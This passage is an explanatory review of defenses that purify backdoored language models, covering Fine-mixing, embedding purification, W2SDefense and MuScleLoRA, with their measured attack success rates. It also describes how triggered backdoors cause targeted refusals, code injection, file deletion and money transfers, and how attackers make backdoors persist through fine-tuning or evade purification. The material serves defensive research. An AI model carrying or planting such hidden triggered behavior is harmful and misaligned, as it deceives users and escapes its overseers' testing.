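# Removing backdoors from language models by fine-tuning

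## What is a backdoor in a language model, and why can ordinary fine-tuning leave it in place?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a language model shows only when its input contains a trigger, a feature of the text that an attacker chose in advance. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Few people train language models from scratch. Most download a model that someone else trained and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples suited to their own task. Anyone who tampers with the model or its training data before the download can plant a backdoor in the model they receive.

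Purification means changing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to disable the backdoor while preserving ordinary performance. The obvious method is to fine-tune the model further on examples the defender trusts. This sometimes works very well but often does almost nothing, so researchers have developed a series of more constrained methods.

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) describes a backdoor in a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf". The classifier gave one scathing sentence about a "lifeless movie" a 0.10% chance of being positive, but a 100% chance when "cf" was inserted before "lifeless". On reviews without the trigger, the backdoored classifiers were 91.5% to 93.1% accurate, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 92.9%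 for a clean classifier.

### Triggers and what they set off

A word trigger is a single word, such as "cf". A sentence trigger is a whole phrase. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) inserted the phrase "I watched this 3D movie" into reviews. A style trigger is a manner of writing, such as formal, bureaucratic prose, which is one of the triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). A syntax trigger is a sentence structure, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause, as in "When the lights came up, the audience left."

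Style and syntax triggers don't need a suspicious word, so defenses that look for one fail against them. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested three methods that look for trigger words in the input and delete them. An attack with a syntax trigger still worked on more than 93% of inputs against each method.

A backdoor in a classifier can only change a label, but one in a text-generating model can change the output in many more ways. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors that slant the sentiment of an answer, make the model refuse harmless requests (targeted refusal), or insert an extra line into the Python code it writes (code injection). Huang and colleagues worked with agents, models that operate software tools, and their triggers led to deleted files and money transfers. This range makes the attacker's goal harder for a defender to guess than it is with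 a two-label classifier.

### What the defender has to work with

Defenses address two different situations. In one, the defender receives a finished model whose weights already contain the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who downloads a third-party sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that others adapt to their own tasks. The user has the suspect weights and a small amount of clean data, which the user trusts to contain no poisoned examples. The user can also download the official version of BERT to serve as a trusted model, meaning one assumed to have no backdoor. The user doesn't know the trigger and lacks the full training set and the computing power to retrain from scratch.

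A defender can start again from the trusted model with only the clean data, but this lowers accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned official BERT on 64 clean sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences, it reached 76.10% accuracy, compared with 92.32% with the full training set. The suspect model is worth repairing because it has already learned the task. Fine-mixing and W2SDefense, the method of Zhao and colleagues, both use a trusted model to repair it. CROW doesn't need a trusted model, and Min and colleagues give their defender only the weights and 100 clean examples.

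In the other situation, the defender receives a poisoned dataset but controls the training. The starting model is presumably sound, and the defender can watch and alter every step. However, nobody has marked the poisoned examples, and there may be few of them. Min and colleagues planted their backdoors with 500 poisoned instructions in a set of about 52,000. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a defense that sets aside the examples a model learns unusually quickly, then trains the model to unlearn them. Another such defense, MuScleLoRA, limits how the model learns from the mixture. Someone who has only a finished model cannot use either defense.

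The trigger is usually unknown in both cases, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*.

### Two measures, and a floor

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. For text generators, which have no single right answer, researchers substitute a score for general helpfulness or a set of capability tests. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

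$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that yield the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered inputs}} \times 100\%$$

Testers typically measure a classifier's attack success rate only on inputs whose correct label differs from the one the attacker wants. Removing a backdoor may not bring this rate to zero, because clean classifiers also make mistakes. Suppose a clean model mislabels 9 of 100 negative reviews as positive. If the trigger "cf" is inserted into all 100, the model will still mislabel about 9, giving it an attack success rate of about 9%. If a backdoored model mislabels all 100 before purification and 14 afterward, the number of errors beyond the clean model's 9 has fallen from 91 to 5.

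Kurita and colleagues measured how often clean models give the attacker's chosen label on triggered inputs. Their clean sentiment classifier labeled 4.2% of triggered negative reviews as positive, and a higher learning rate with smaller batches raised this to 6.3%. For a detector of offensive posts, the same change raised the rate from 7.3% to 13.9%. A reported attack success rate of 15% is therefore hard to interpret without the clean model's rate. Success rates are easier to interpret for text generators when the attacker's chosen output is unusual. Kim and colleagues trained models to answer triggered requests with "You are stupid!", which a clean model would almost never output.

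### Why clean examples may not touch the backdoor

Fine-tuning works by repeated small steps. At each step the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are wrong, and then the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce it. Write θ for the weights, η for the step size and $L_{\text{clean}}$ for the loss on clean examples. Let $L_{\text{trigger}}$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when the backdoor works. Kurita and colleagues show that one step of clean fine-tuning changes the attacker's loss by approximately

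$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

The backdoor weakens only when this quantity is positive, which means the two gradients point in opposing directions. The quantity may stay near zero for several reasons.

A backdoored model already does its ordinary task well, so its loss on clean examples is small. The gradient of that loss tends to be small too, so fine-tuning on clean examples barely changes the weights.

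Fine-tuning on clean examples does not penalize the model's response to the trigger. If two models give identical outputs on every clean example, but one also classifies any review containing "cf" as positive, their clean losses are the same. Minimizing that loss therefore does not favor either model, and any damage to the backdoor is a side effect of other changes to the model.

A language model first looks up each token (a word or fragment of a word) in a table that stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. If a classifier is fine-tuned on clean data that never contains the trigger word "cf", the embedding for "cf" isn't used and receives no gradient. Kurita and colleagues exploited this. Before poisoning the model, they replaced the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words typical of positive reviews. Fine-tuning then presumably helps the attacker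 a little, because the later layers must still treat words like "great" as signs of a good review, and the trigger's embedding resembles theirs.

The untouched embeddings of rare trigger words cannot fully explain why backdoors survive fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor triggered by a sentence of common words survived just as well as those triggered by rare words.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the missing penalty almost directly. They fine-tuned backdoored models on ordinary instructions, and separately on the same instructions with the trigger inserted and the good answers unchanged. Across six attacks on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, the average attack success rate was 69.25% after fine-tuning on the ordinary instructions and 29.42% after fine-tuning on those with triggers. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the rates were 65.42% and 29.58%. Penalizing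 the triggered response evidently helps a lot, but a defender must know the trigger to do it this way. It also did little against code injection, which still succeeded at least 84% of the time on Gemma, perhaps because the training instructions were general and the backdoor acts on requests for code.

### LoRA

Large models add a further complication, because adjusting all their weights is expensive. Many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the new matrix is

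$$W' = W + BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number, the rank. With d and k both 4,096 and r equal to 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a backdoor is harder to forget when most weights stay as the attacker left them, because the internal features that carry it may stay too. Their measurements are consistent with this. After LoRA fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data, a backdoor with the word trigger "mn" still succeeded 99.78% of the time in Llama 3 and 92.85% in Qwen2.5. A backdoor with a syntax trigger succeeded only 17% to 25% of the time on that dataset, but 77.60% to 95.20% of the time on a news-classification task.

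The theory behind the argument is loose, and the small number of weights LoRA trains is probably not the main obstacle to removing a backdoor. Min and colleagues planted their backdoors through LoRA, so a low-rank change is big enough to hold one. Zhao and colleagues found that raising the rank did not solve the problem, and their own remedy, W2SDefense, also trains only a small number of weights. BERT kept its backdoors even when LoRA was not used. The training objective seems to matter more than the number of weights that can change.

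### How often plain fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning has had its worst results on BERT. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored classifiers on 64 clean sentences, the seven attacks they tested still had an average success rate of 99.99% or 100% on each of three review datasets. Sixty-four sentences is very little, but using more data does not guarantee removal. The strongest attack of Kurita and colleagues still succeeded 100% of the time after standard fine-tuning on SST-2. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and smaller batches reduced its success rate to 63.1%, and that of a simpler attack to 39.5%, but also lowered accuracy on clean text by up to two percentage points.

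Results for text generators are much more mixed. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 clean instructions, the average success rate over five attacks fell only from 90.12% to 62.97% for targeted refusal on Llama-2-13B. For code injection on CodeLlama-7B, it fell from 63.41% to 3.07%, which most people would accept as removing the backdoor.

Results for individual attacks vary widely around the averages. Two of the refusal attacks on Llama-2-13B began at almost the same strength, but one ended at 1.10% and the other at 85.28%. On the smaller Llama-2-7B, one refusal backdoor became more reliable, rising from 94.50% to 98.45%. Min and colleagues suggest that too little clean data, or overfitting to it, can reinforce a backdoor.

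Code injection is not inherently easy to remove. Kim and colleagues tested four fine-tuning defenses, including plain fine-tuning, against a word-triggered backdoor that made Qwen3-4B insert a secret key into code. After the best defense, the backdoor still succeeded 74% of the time. Their averages for plain fine-tuning, quoted above, have standard deviations of more than 40 points, which means that fine-tuning removed some backdoors almost entirely and left others almost untouched. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether fine-tuning has removed the backdoor.

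### Fine-pruning, and attackers who plan ahead

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed an early alternative to fine-tuning alone for image and speech models. It builds on the observation that backdoors often use neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. Fine-tuning on clean data cannot change these neurons, because inactive neurons receive no updates. The defender therefore runs clean inputs through the model, removes the least active neurons one at a time until accuracy starts to drop, and then fine-tunes. On a speech recognizer, fine-tuning alone cut attack success from 77% to 43.5%, while fine-pruning cut it to 2%. On a traffic-sign detector, fine-tuning alone cut attack success from 99.1% to 92.1%, while fine-pruning cut it to 28.8%.

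This did not carry over to language models. Zhang and colleagues found that after fine-pruning, the average attack success rate on BERT was still 99.69% or higher. Their method differed somewhat from the original, though, because it removed individual weights by size rather than inactive neurons.

Liu and colleagues also tested their defense against an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with knowledge of the defense it will meet. They pruned a clean network, trained the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then put the deleted neurons back as decoys. Pruning this network removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor. The defense still worked in this case because it included a fine-tuning step. The backdoor now shared its neurons with ordinary behavior, so fine-tuning on clean examples could change them.

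A persistent backdoor is one that keeps working after later training, whether or not its maker had a particular defense in mind. The best-known examples, in the Sleeper Agents models of 2024, survived safety training. Attackers can also train for persistence directly. Kurita and colleagues added a term to the attacker's loss that penalizes conflict between the backdoor's gradient and the gradient of the victim's expected fine-tuning, so that fine-tuning undoes less of the backdoor. In one test, they poisoned BERT using IMDb film reviews and then fine-tuned it on SST-2. The backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning was 99.8% with the extra term and 14.5% without it.

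## How can a trusted model help to remove a backdoor?

Clean examples don't show how a model should respond to a trigger it has already learned. A trusted model can provide some of this information because it never learned the trigger. Fine-mixing copies weights from a trusted model into the suspect one. W2SDefense trains the suspect model to produce internal features like those of a trusted model.

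### Fine-mixing

Zhang and colleagues start from two versions of the same network: official BERT, and a suspect classifier that someone made by fine-tuning official BERT. Every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Fine-mixing builds a third network by choosing at random, weight by weight, which version to use:

$$w_i^{\text{mixed}} = m_i\,w_i^{\text{backdoored}} + (1-m_i)\,w_i^{\text{official}}$$

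The subscript i numbers the weights. The mask m is a random list of zeros and ones, with one entry $m_i$ for each weight. A one keeps the backdoored weight and a zero restores the official weight. The share of ones, ρ, is the fraction of backdoored weights kept. (Zhang and colleagues describe ρ the other way round in one passage, but their search procedure and chosen values fit this definition.)

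With ten invented weights and ρ = 0.2, the mask keeps two backdoored weights:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| Backdoored | 0.25 | −0.45 | 0.40 | 0.68 | −0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.61 | −0.75 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
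| Mixed | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.61 | −0.80 |

Suppose the backdoor needs the attacker's values for both weight 3 and weight 6. This mask keeps weight 3 but resets weight 6, so the backdoor stops working. A mask that keeps two of the ten weights at random has a 1 in 45 chance of keeping both weight 3 and weight 6.

BERT has about 110 million weights, and both the backdoor and the ordinary task presumably depend on many of them, so mixing damages both. In one SST-2 test, mixing with ρ near 0.3 disabled a word-triggered backdoor but also greatly reduced accuracy on clean text. The defender therefore fine-tunes the mixed network on 64 clean sentences for 640 steps. This restores performance on the task, and the clean sentences don't reteach the backdoor. Fine-tuning probably achieves more here than on the original backdoored classifier because the mixed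 network's mistakes on clean text produce a large loss and a large gradient.

A smaller ρ removes more of the backdoor, but also more of what the model learned about the task. The defender can't measure attack success without knowing the trigger, so Zhang and colleagues chose ρ by clean accuracy instead. For SST-2 they set a threshold of 89%, about three points below the accuracy of a classifier trained on the full clean dataset. They tried ρ = 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and so on, and stopped at the first value that passed the threshold. On SST-2 the search ended between 0.1 and 0.3. They measured accuracy on a clean validation set, so the defender needs more labeled data than the 64 training sentences.

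Fine-pruning, which sets weights to zero before fine-tuning, left a word-triggered backdoor with a 100% success rate at a threshold of 85%. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 80%, fine-pruning cut the success rate to 21.85%. Fine-mixing had already cut it to 14.19% at 89% accuracy. Zeroing enough weights can largely remove this backdoor, but official weights are a much better replacement than zeros if the classifier is to remain useful.

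### Embedding purification

A mask that covers the whole network may leave a trigger word's embedding in place, and fine-tuning cannot repair an embedding that never appears in the clean data. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the embeddings separately. They compare each word's embedding in the suspect classifier with its embedding in official BERT and compute a score:

$$s_i = \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\delta}_i \rVert_2}{\log \max(f_i, 20)}$$

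The numerator is the distance that the embedding of word i moved, and $f_i$ is the word's frequency in a large collection of ordinary text. The logarithm comes from a model of training as a random walk. Each appearance of a word moves its embedding a little, and the total distance grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of appearances. A trigger such as "cf" is rare in ordinary text but common in the poisoned data, so its embedding moves much further than expected from its frequency in ordinary text.

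Suppose a common word appears a million times in the reference text and its embedding moved by 0.6. With natural logarithms, its score is 0.6/13.8, or 0.04. A rare word whose embedding moved by 1.3 scores 1.3/3.0, or 0.43. The gap was similar in a real SST-2 classifier, where the trigger scored 0.4353 and every other word scored below 0.1.

Embedding purification resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their official embeddings, so the defender doesn't have to decide which word is the trigger. Resetting 100 words gave similar results, while resetting more than 1,000 slightly reduced accuracy.

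Purification matters most against attacks that work through the embeddings. Against an attack that changed only the trigger's embedding, fine-mixing without purification left a success rate of 44.63%, and adding purification reduced it to 14.25%. But purification is not enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues combined it with fine-pruning, ordinary word and sentence triggers still succeeded 100% of the time, presumably because later layers also held those backdoors.

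### Where Fine-mixing works and where it struggles

Fine-mixing with embedding purification reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on SST-2 from 100% to 16.64%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.70% to 89.53%. The average attack success rate after treatment was 17.92% on IMDb reviews and 12.03% on Amazon reviews, although one word-triggered backdoor on IMDb still succeeded 66.19% of the time.

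Some of the remaining 16.64% is ordinary error. In *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024), a clean BERT classifier gave the attacker's label to 8.6% of SST-2 sentences with a word trigger, 3.8% with a sentence trigger and 16.8% with a syntax trigger. The triggers and training differed somewhat from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Fine-mixing nearly eliminated the syntax backdoor, whose success rate fell from 97.52% to 22.07%, and left some trace of the word and sentence backdoors.

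Tasks that compare two sentences were harder. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and in QNLI, it judges whether a passage answers a question. Zhang and colleagues lowered the accuracy threshold to 80% for both, accepting a loss of about ten points. After Fine-mixing, one QQP backdoor with a sentence trigger still succeeded 88.71% of the time with 64 examples, 46.31% with 128, and 37.75% with 512. The success rate of a similar QNLI backdoor fell from 86.02% with 64 examples to 21.85% with 512.

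In the QNLI case with 64 examples, attack success stayed above 70% at every value of ρ, so a better choice of ρ would not have removed the backdoor. The defender would have seen only that the classifier had passed its accuracy threshold.

Later tests also produced weaker results. In *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested Fine-mixing on BERT across four datasets, including QQP and QNLI. Afterward, the attacks still succeeded on average 39.75% of the time with word triggers and 52.07% with sentence triggers. They proposed replacing the random mask with an estimate of how likely each weight is to be clean. The estimate compares how far the weight moved with how strongly it affects the loss on clean data. This lowered the averages to 31.82% and 25.78%, so the backdoors still often worked.

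### An attacker who knows about Fine-mixing

Zhang and colleagues designed an adaptive attack against embedding purification, in which the attacker heavily penalizes large values in the trigger's embedding during poisoning. This makes the embedding harder to single out and pushes the backdoor into the rest of the network. After Fine-mixing, the attack succeeded 21.85% of the time on SST-2 and 32.48% on QNLI, compared with 14.19% and 21.77% for an ordinary word trigger. Some of the increase may come from this test's higher accuracy thresholds (90% and 85%), which can force the defender to keep more backdoored weights.

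They also tested a version of Fine-mixing that keeps the weights that changed most, which probably matter most to the task, and resets the rest. The adaptive attack succeeded against this version 59.46% of the time on SST-2 and 60.23% on QNLI.

An attacker can predict which weights this version will keep, but cannot predict a random mask. In the ten-weight example, weights 3 and 6 changed most, so selection by size would always keep both and preserve the whole backdoor. Zhang and colleagues add that a defender searching through a short list of values for ρ can easily miss the range in which selection by size works. In one SST-2 test, that range was 0.01 to 0.05, while random selection worked between 0.05 and 0.3.

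The adaptive attack targets the embedding step more directly than the mixing step. A harder test of random mixing would be a backdoor spread so widely that almost any fifth of the weights could carry it.

### W2SDefense

Fine-mixing needs a trusted model with the same architecture as the suspect one. Zhao and colleagues remove that requirement with knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. In their main tests, the teacher is BERT and the students are poisoned versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Vicuna (a chatbot built on an earlier Llama), each with seven or eight billion weights.

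The defender first fine-tunes all of BERT's weights on clean examples of the task. An extra layer converts BERT's features, the numbers in its final hidden layer, to the same width as the student's. The defender then trains the student through LoRA on the clean examples, minimizing a loss with three parts:

$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{ce}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{kd}} + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{fa}}$$

The first part, $\ell_{\text{ce}}$, is the usual penalty for wrong labels. It preserves clean accuracy, and training on it alone would be plain LoRA fine-tuning. The second part penalizes differences between the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to each label:

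$$\ell_{\text{kd}} = T^2 \sum P_t \log\frac{P_t}{P_s}$$

$P_t$ and $P_s$ are the two sets of probabilities. The temperature T, set to 2, flattens them so that less likely labels count for more. The third part is feature alignment, which penalizes the squared distance between the student's final features $h_s$ and the teacher's final features $h_t$:

$$\ell_{\text{fa}} = \operatorname{mean}\left(\lVert h_s - h_t\rVert_2^2\right)$$

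The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each part.

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the loss in turn to see which ones mattered. The attack was a sentence trigger on SST-2, and the figures are attack success rates:

| Training loss | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.89% | 90.21% | 83.06% |
| Labels and distillation | 84.27% | 91.20% | 68.54% |
| Labels and feature alignment | 5.39% | 5.83% | 32.56% |
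| All three parts | 9.13% | 10.89% | 10.89% |

Feature alignment did most of the work. On Llama 3 and Vicuna it did slightly better without distillation, although Qwen2.5 benefited from having both.

None of the three parts uses a triggered input, so the loss never directly penalizes the backdoor. A plausible explanation for why the backdoor is still removed is that the poisoned student already labels clean text correctly and mostly agrees with the teacher, so the first two parts have little to correct, but its features start out quite unlike BERT's. Feature alignment forces the student to rebuild them, which may break the path from the trigger to the attacker's label. If so, the disruption may matter more than anything the teacher has learned. Replacing BERT with GPT-2, another small language model, worked about as well, but Zhao and colleagues report no test with an untrained teacher, which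 would help to determine whether the teacher's training matters.

On SST-2, the word trigger in Llama 3 succeeded 99.78% of the time after plain LoRA fine-tuning, but only 2.20% of the time after W2SDefense. Clean accuracy hardly changed, from 96.05% to 95.83%. Fine-tuning all of Llama 3's weights without a teacher also worked well, leaving attack success at 7.37%. The teacher made a much larger difference in Qwen2.5, where full fine-tuning without it left attack success at 80.74%, compared with 7.04% after W2SDefense.

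W2SDefense did worse against syntax triggers on AG's News, a dataset of news articles in four categories. The backdoor still succeeded 37.60% of the time on Llama 3 and 46.80% on Vicuna. Zhao and colleagues suggest that backdoors are harder to unlearn when a task has more than two labels. The number of labels cannot be the whole explanation, because W2SDefense cut the word trigger's success rate on the same dataset to below 10% on all three models.

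W2SDefense also reduced attack success in text generation, from 95.62% to 0.19%. In this test, Qwen2.5 summarized radiology reports, and the backdoor made it write "no special concern needed" when the trigger appeared. The teacher was a smaller model with the same architecture as the student, rather than BERT, so the defender needed a trusted model that could already generate text.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for both defenses on three open models. The backdoors succeeded 93% to 99% of the time before any defense, 27% to 35% after Fine-mixing, and 44% to 60% after W2SDefense. However, the paper was presenting a competing method, and it used a fixed 1:4 mixing ratio instead of searching for ρ. The triggers included typing errors and repeated words, and the attackers' outputs included hate speech and misinformation. The good classification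 results may not carry over to such open-ended backdoors.

### Is the suspect model worth repairing?

Fine-mixing has a clear advantage when clean data is scarce. With 64 SST-2 sentences, it gives accuracy about 13 points higher than starting again from official BERT. The case for it is weaker on QQP. With 512 examples, Fine-mixing gives 80.33% accuracy and starting again gives 77.20%, but the Fine-mixing classifier keeps a backdoor that works 37.75% of the time. Many defenders would accept three points less accuracy to avoid the backdoor.

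W2SDefense assumes the defender has a clean training set large enough to train the teacher. Zhao and colleagues used 8,000 articles for AG's News. A defender with that much data may not need the poisoned model, and is better off using a clean copy if one can be downloaded. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a clean copy of Llama 3 on SST-2 with plain LoRA, it reached 95.94% accuracy, slightly above the repaired model's 95.83%.

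The repair makes sense when no clean version of the large model exists, or when its maker gave it other valuable skills that the defender cannot reproduce. The repaired model would then have to keep those skills, and accuracy on one classification task doesn't show whether it does. Rachapudi and colleagues measured perplexity on short stories, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Llama 3's perplexity rose from 5.83 to 10.19 after W2SDefense and to 13.37 after Fine-mixing, which suggests that both defenses can damage a model's general language ability.

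### The information-theoretic argument

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect W2SDefense to work. It concerns mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They argue that the student's features $\hat{X}_s$ carry at least as much information about the output Y after W2SDefense as after plain LoRA fine-tuning:

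$$I(\hat{X}_s^{\text{W2SDefense}}; Y) \ge I(\hat{X}_s; Y)$$

During the defense, Y consists of labels for clean examples, so the inequality concerns how well the features support the ordinary task. A backdoored model's features can predict every clean label perfectly while the model still responds to the trigger, so the inequality can hold whether or not the backdoor remains.

In *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) used an inequality of the same form to argue for the opposite outcome. A poisoned small teacher passed its backdoor to a large student through a very similar three-part loss. The outcome depends on what the teacher and the training data contain, which the inequality does not specify, so the evidence for W2SDefense comes from experiments.

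### Finding a model to trust

Both defenses depend on the trusted model being clean. If official BERT contained the same backdoor as the suspect classifier, every weight in the mixed network would come from a backdoored model. A poisoned teacher might do less harm in W2SDefense, because clean examples would not activate its backdoor, but the defender would have no good reason to expect the student's backdoor to disappear. Zhang and colleagues assume that weights from an official repository are clean. This is reasonable for a well-known model from Google, but less so for one from a publisher the defender knows little about.

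A defender may be unable to get matching official weights even from an honest publisher, because they may not know which official version the suspect model came from. Ding, Niu and Yi (2025), in *MBTSAD*, point out that someone may also have pruned the model, changed its architecture or distilled it into a smaller one, in which case no matching official weights exist. They instead make a teacher by retraining a copy of the suspect model on clean sentences whose words are split at random points, so that "funny" becomes "fu nny". The original suspect model then learns to imitate the copy's attention patterns, which determine how much each word influences the others. This method needs no outside model, but their defender had a fifth of the clean training set, far more than 64 sentences.

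Another approach is to combine several models without fully trusting any of them. Arora and colleagues average the weights of models trained for the same task, on the theory that this dilutes each model's backdoor if the others do not share it. When they averaged five BERT classifiers with five different backdoors on SST-2, success rates fell from 100% to 17.3% for the word trigger and 4.0% for the sentence trigger, with no further training. Averaging one backdoored classifier with one clean classifier only reduced the word trigger's success rate to 59.3%. The approach fails if an attacker has planted the same backdoor in several of the models. It also did not work consistently on larger models. When Zhao and colleagues tested merging against a word trigger, the backdoor still succeeded 10.56% of the time on Vicuna and 86.58% on Qwen2.5.

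Other defenses don't need a trusted model. The method of Kim and colleagues edits the weights directly to suppress the internal activity that distinguishes triggered responses from ordinary ones, but the defender must already have identified the trigger. CROW requires neither a trusted model nor knowledge of the trigger.

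## How can limits on training weaken a trigger the defender does not know?

A defender who has no trusted model and doesn't know the trigger can still restrict how a model trains. MuScleLoRA restricts a clean model while it trains on a poisoned dataset, so that it learns the task but not the backdoor. CROW retrains a model that already has a backdoor and penalizes abrupt changes in its internal state from one layer to the next. Both need only about a hundred clean examples.

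### Why models learn backdoors quickly

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced MuScleLoRA in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. They observed that models learn a backdoor faster than the ordinary task, and explained this in terms of frequency, which here means how sharply the output changes as the input changes. For example, sin(28x) has a higher frequency than sin(x) because it oscillates 28 times as fast. Neural networks tend to fit the low-frequency parts of a pattern before the high-frequency parts.

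To measure this, Wu and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 reviews that they had poisoned with rare words or with the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". They split each output $y_i$ into two parts. The low-frequency part is a weighted average of the outputs on all the examples, in which similar texts count for most:

$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{\sum_j G_{ij}\,y_j}{\sum_j G_{ij}}, \qquad G_{ij} = e^{-\lVert e_i - e_j\rVert^2/2\delta}$$

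Here $e_i$ is the embedding of example i's text, and δ, set to 4, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The high-frequency part is the remainder, $y_i - y_i^{\text{low}}$. If a review and all its neighbors have an output of 1, the average is 1 and nothing remains. If half the neighbors have an output of 1 and the other half have −1, the average is near 0 and almost the whole output counts as high-frequency.

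Wu and colleagues split the model's output into low-frequency and high-frequency parts, separately for clean and triggered reviews. On triggered reviews, the low-frequency part made up nearly the whole output throughout training, and the high-frequency part was typically about a hundred times smaller than on clean reviews. The model's low-frequency error also fell much faster on triggered reviews.

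The result follows partly from what a backdoor is. Every triggered review has the same label, so averaging over triggered reviews changes very little. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the backdoor as a many-to-one mapping and the ordinary task as many-to-many. Comparing each triggered review with its untriggered original would instead suggest high frequency, because adding "cf" barely changes the text but flips the label. "Low frequency" therefore describes how uniformly the model behaves once the trigger is present, not how it switches between its two behaviors.

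The faster learning itself is better supported, and other defenses use it to find poisoned examples. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) converts each training example's gradient into frequencies, then clusters the examples. ProtegoFed adapts this to training data spread across several organizations and found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples in its main tests. However, these frequencies describe how the numbers vary across a gradient matrix, while those in MuScleLoRA's explanation describe how the output varies with the input, so the success of these methods doesn't directly confirm that explanation.

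### The three parts of MuScleLoRA

MuScleLoRA freezes a clean model and trains only LoRA weights added to its attention layers, the layers that combine information from different words. With fewer weights to adjust, the model has less capacity to learn a backdoor as well as the task.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) found that LoRA's additions are much weaker than the weights they modify, as measured by the most that each matrix can stretch an input. Additions that weak tend to leave the original behavior in place. This would explain why LoRA is a poor way to remove a backdoor that is already in the weights, but it presumably helps the defender if the original weights are sound.

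Next, MuScleLoRA inserts scaling factors into the LoRA addition in one layer near the model's output. For an input x, the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + R\,(S \odot Lx)$$

$W_0$ is the frozen weight matrix. L reduces x to a short list of numbers, S multiplies each number by its own fixed factor, and R expands the result to full width. For the standard-sized BERT, the factors are 1, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28. A function that changes sharply with x changes gently with a scaled-up x. For example, if z = 28x, sin(28x) becomes sin(z). Networks learn gentle functions sooner, so the scaling should help the network learn the ordinary task as quickly as the backdoor.

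The frequency explanation may not be needed. Multiplying by S and then by R is the same as multiplying by a single matrix with larger entries, so a plain LoRA addition of the same size could represent the same changes. The factors can only affect how quickly training reaches those changes, much as a higher learning rate for some of the weights would. Wu and colleagues show that the model learns the clean task faster with scaling, but they don't compare scaling with raising the learning rate for those weights. The factors also depend on the model (they are 1, 2, 3 and 4 for Llama-2-7B), and the defender needs preliminary training runs to choose them.

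The last part, gradient alignment, uses 96 clean examples for BERT and 128 for larger models. At each step, the training program computes a gradient g from a batch of untrusted data and a gradient $g_c$ from a batch of clean data. It then replaces g with a vector that points along $g_c$:

$$g_a = \frac{|g\cdot g_c|}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with g = (3, −4) and $g_c$ = (1, 1). Then $g\cdot g_c$ = 3 − 4 = −1, so following g would make the model worse on the clean batch. Since $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ = 2, the aligned gradient is |−1|/2 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). Without the absolute value, it would be (−0.5, −0.5), and following it would also make the model worse on the clean batch.

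Training only along the clean gradient can leave the model short of information about the task, so MuScleLoRA mixes some of the original gradient back in:

$$\hat g = (1-\mu)\,g_a + \mu\,g$$

With μ = 0.1, the example gives 0.9 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.1 × (3, −4) = (0.75, 0.05). A training step with this gradient still improves the model on the clean batch, because the dot product of (0.75, 0.05) and (1, 1) is positive (0.8). For BERT, μ rises gradually from 0 to 0.1 during training.

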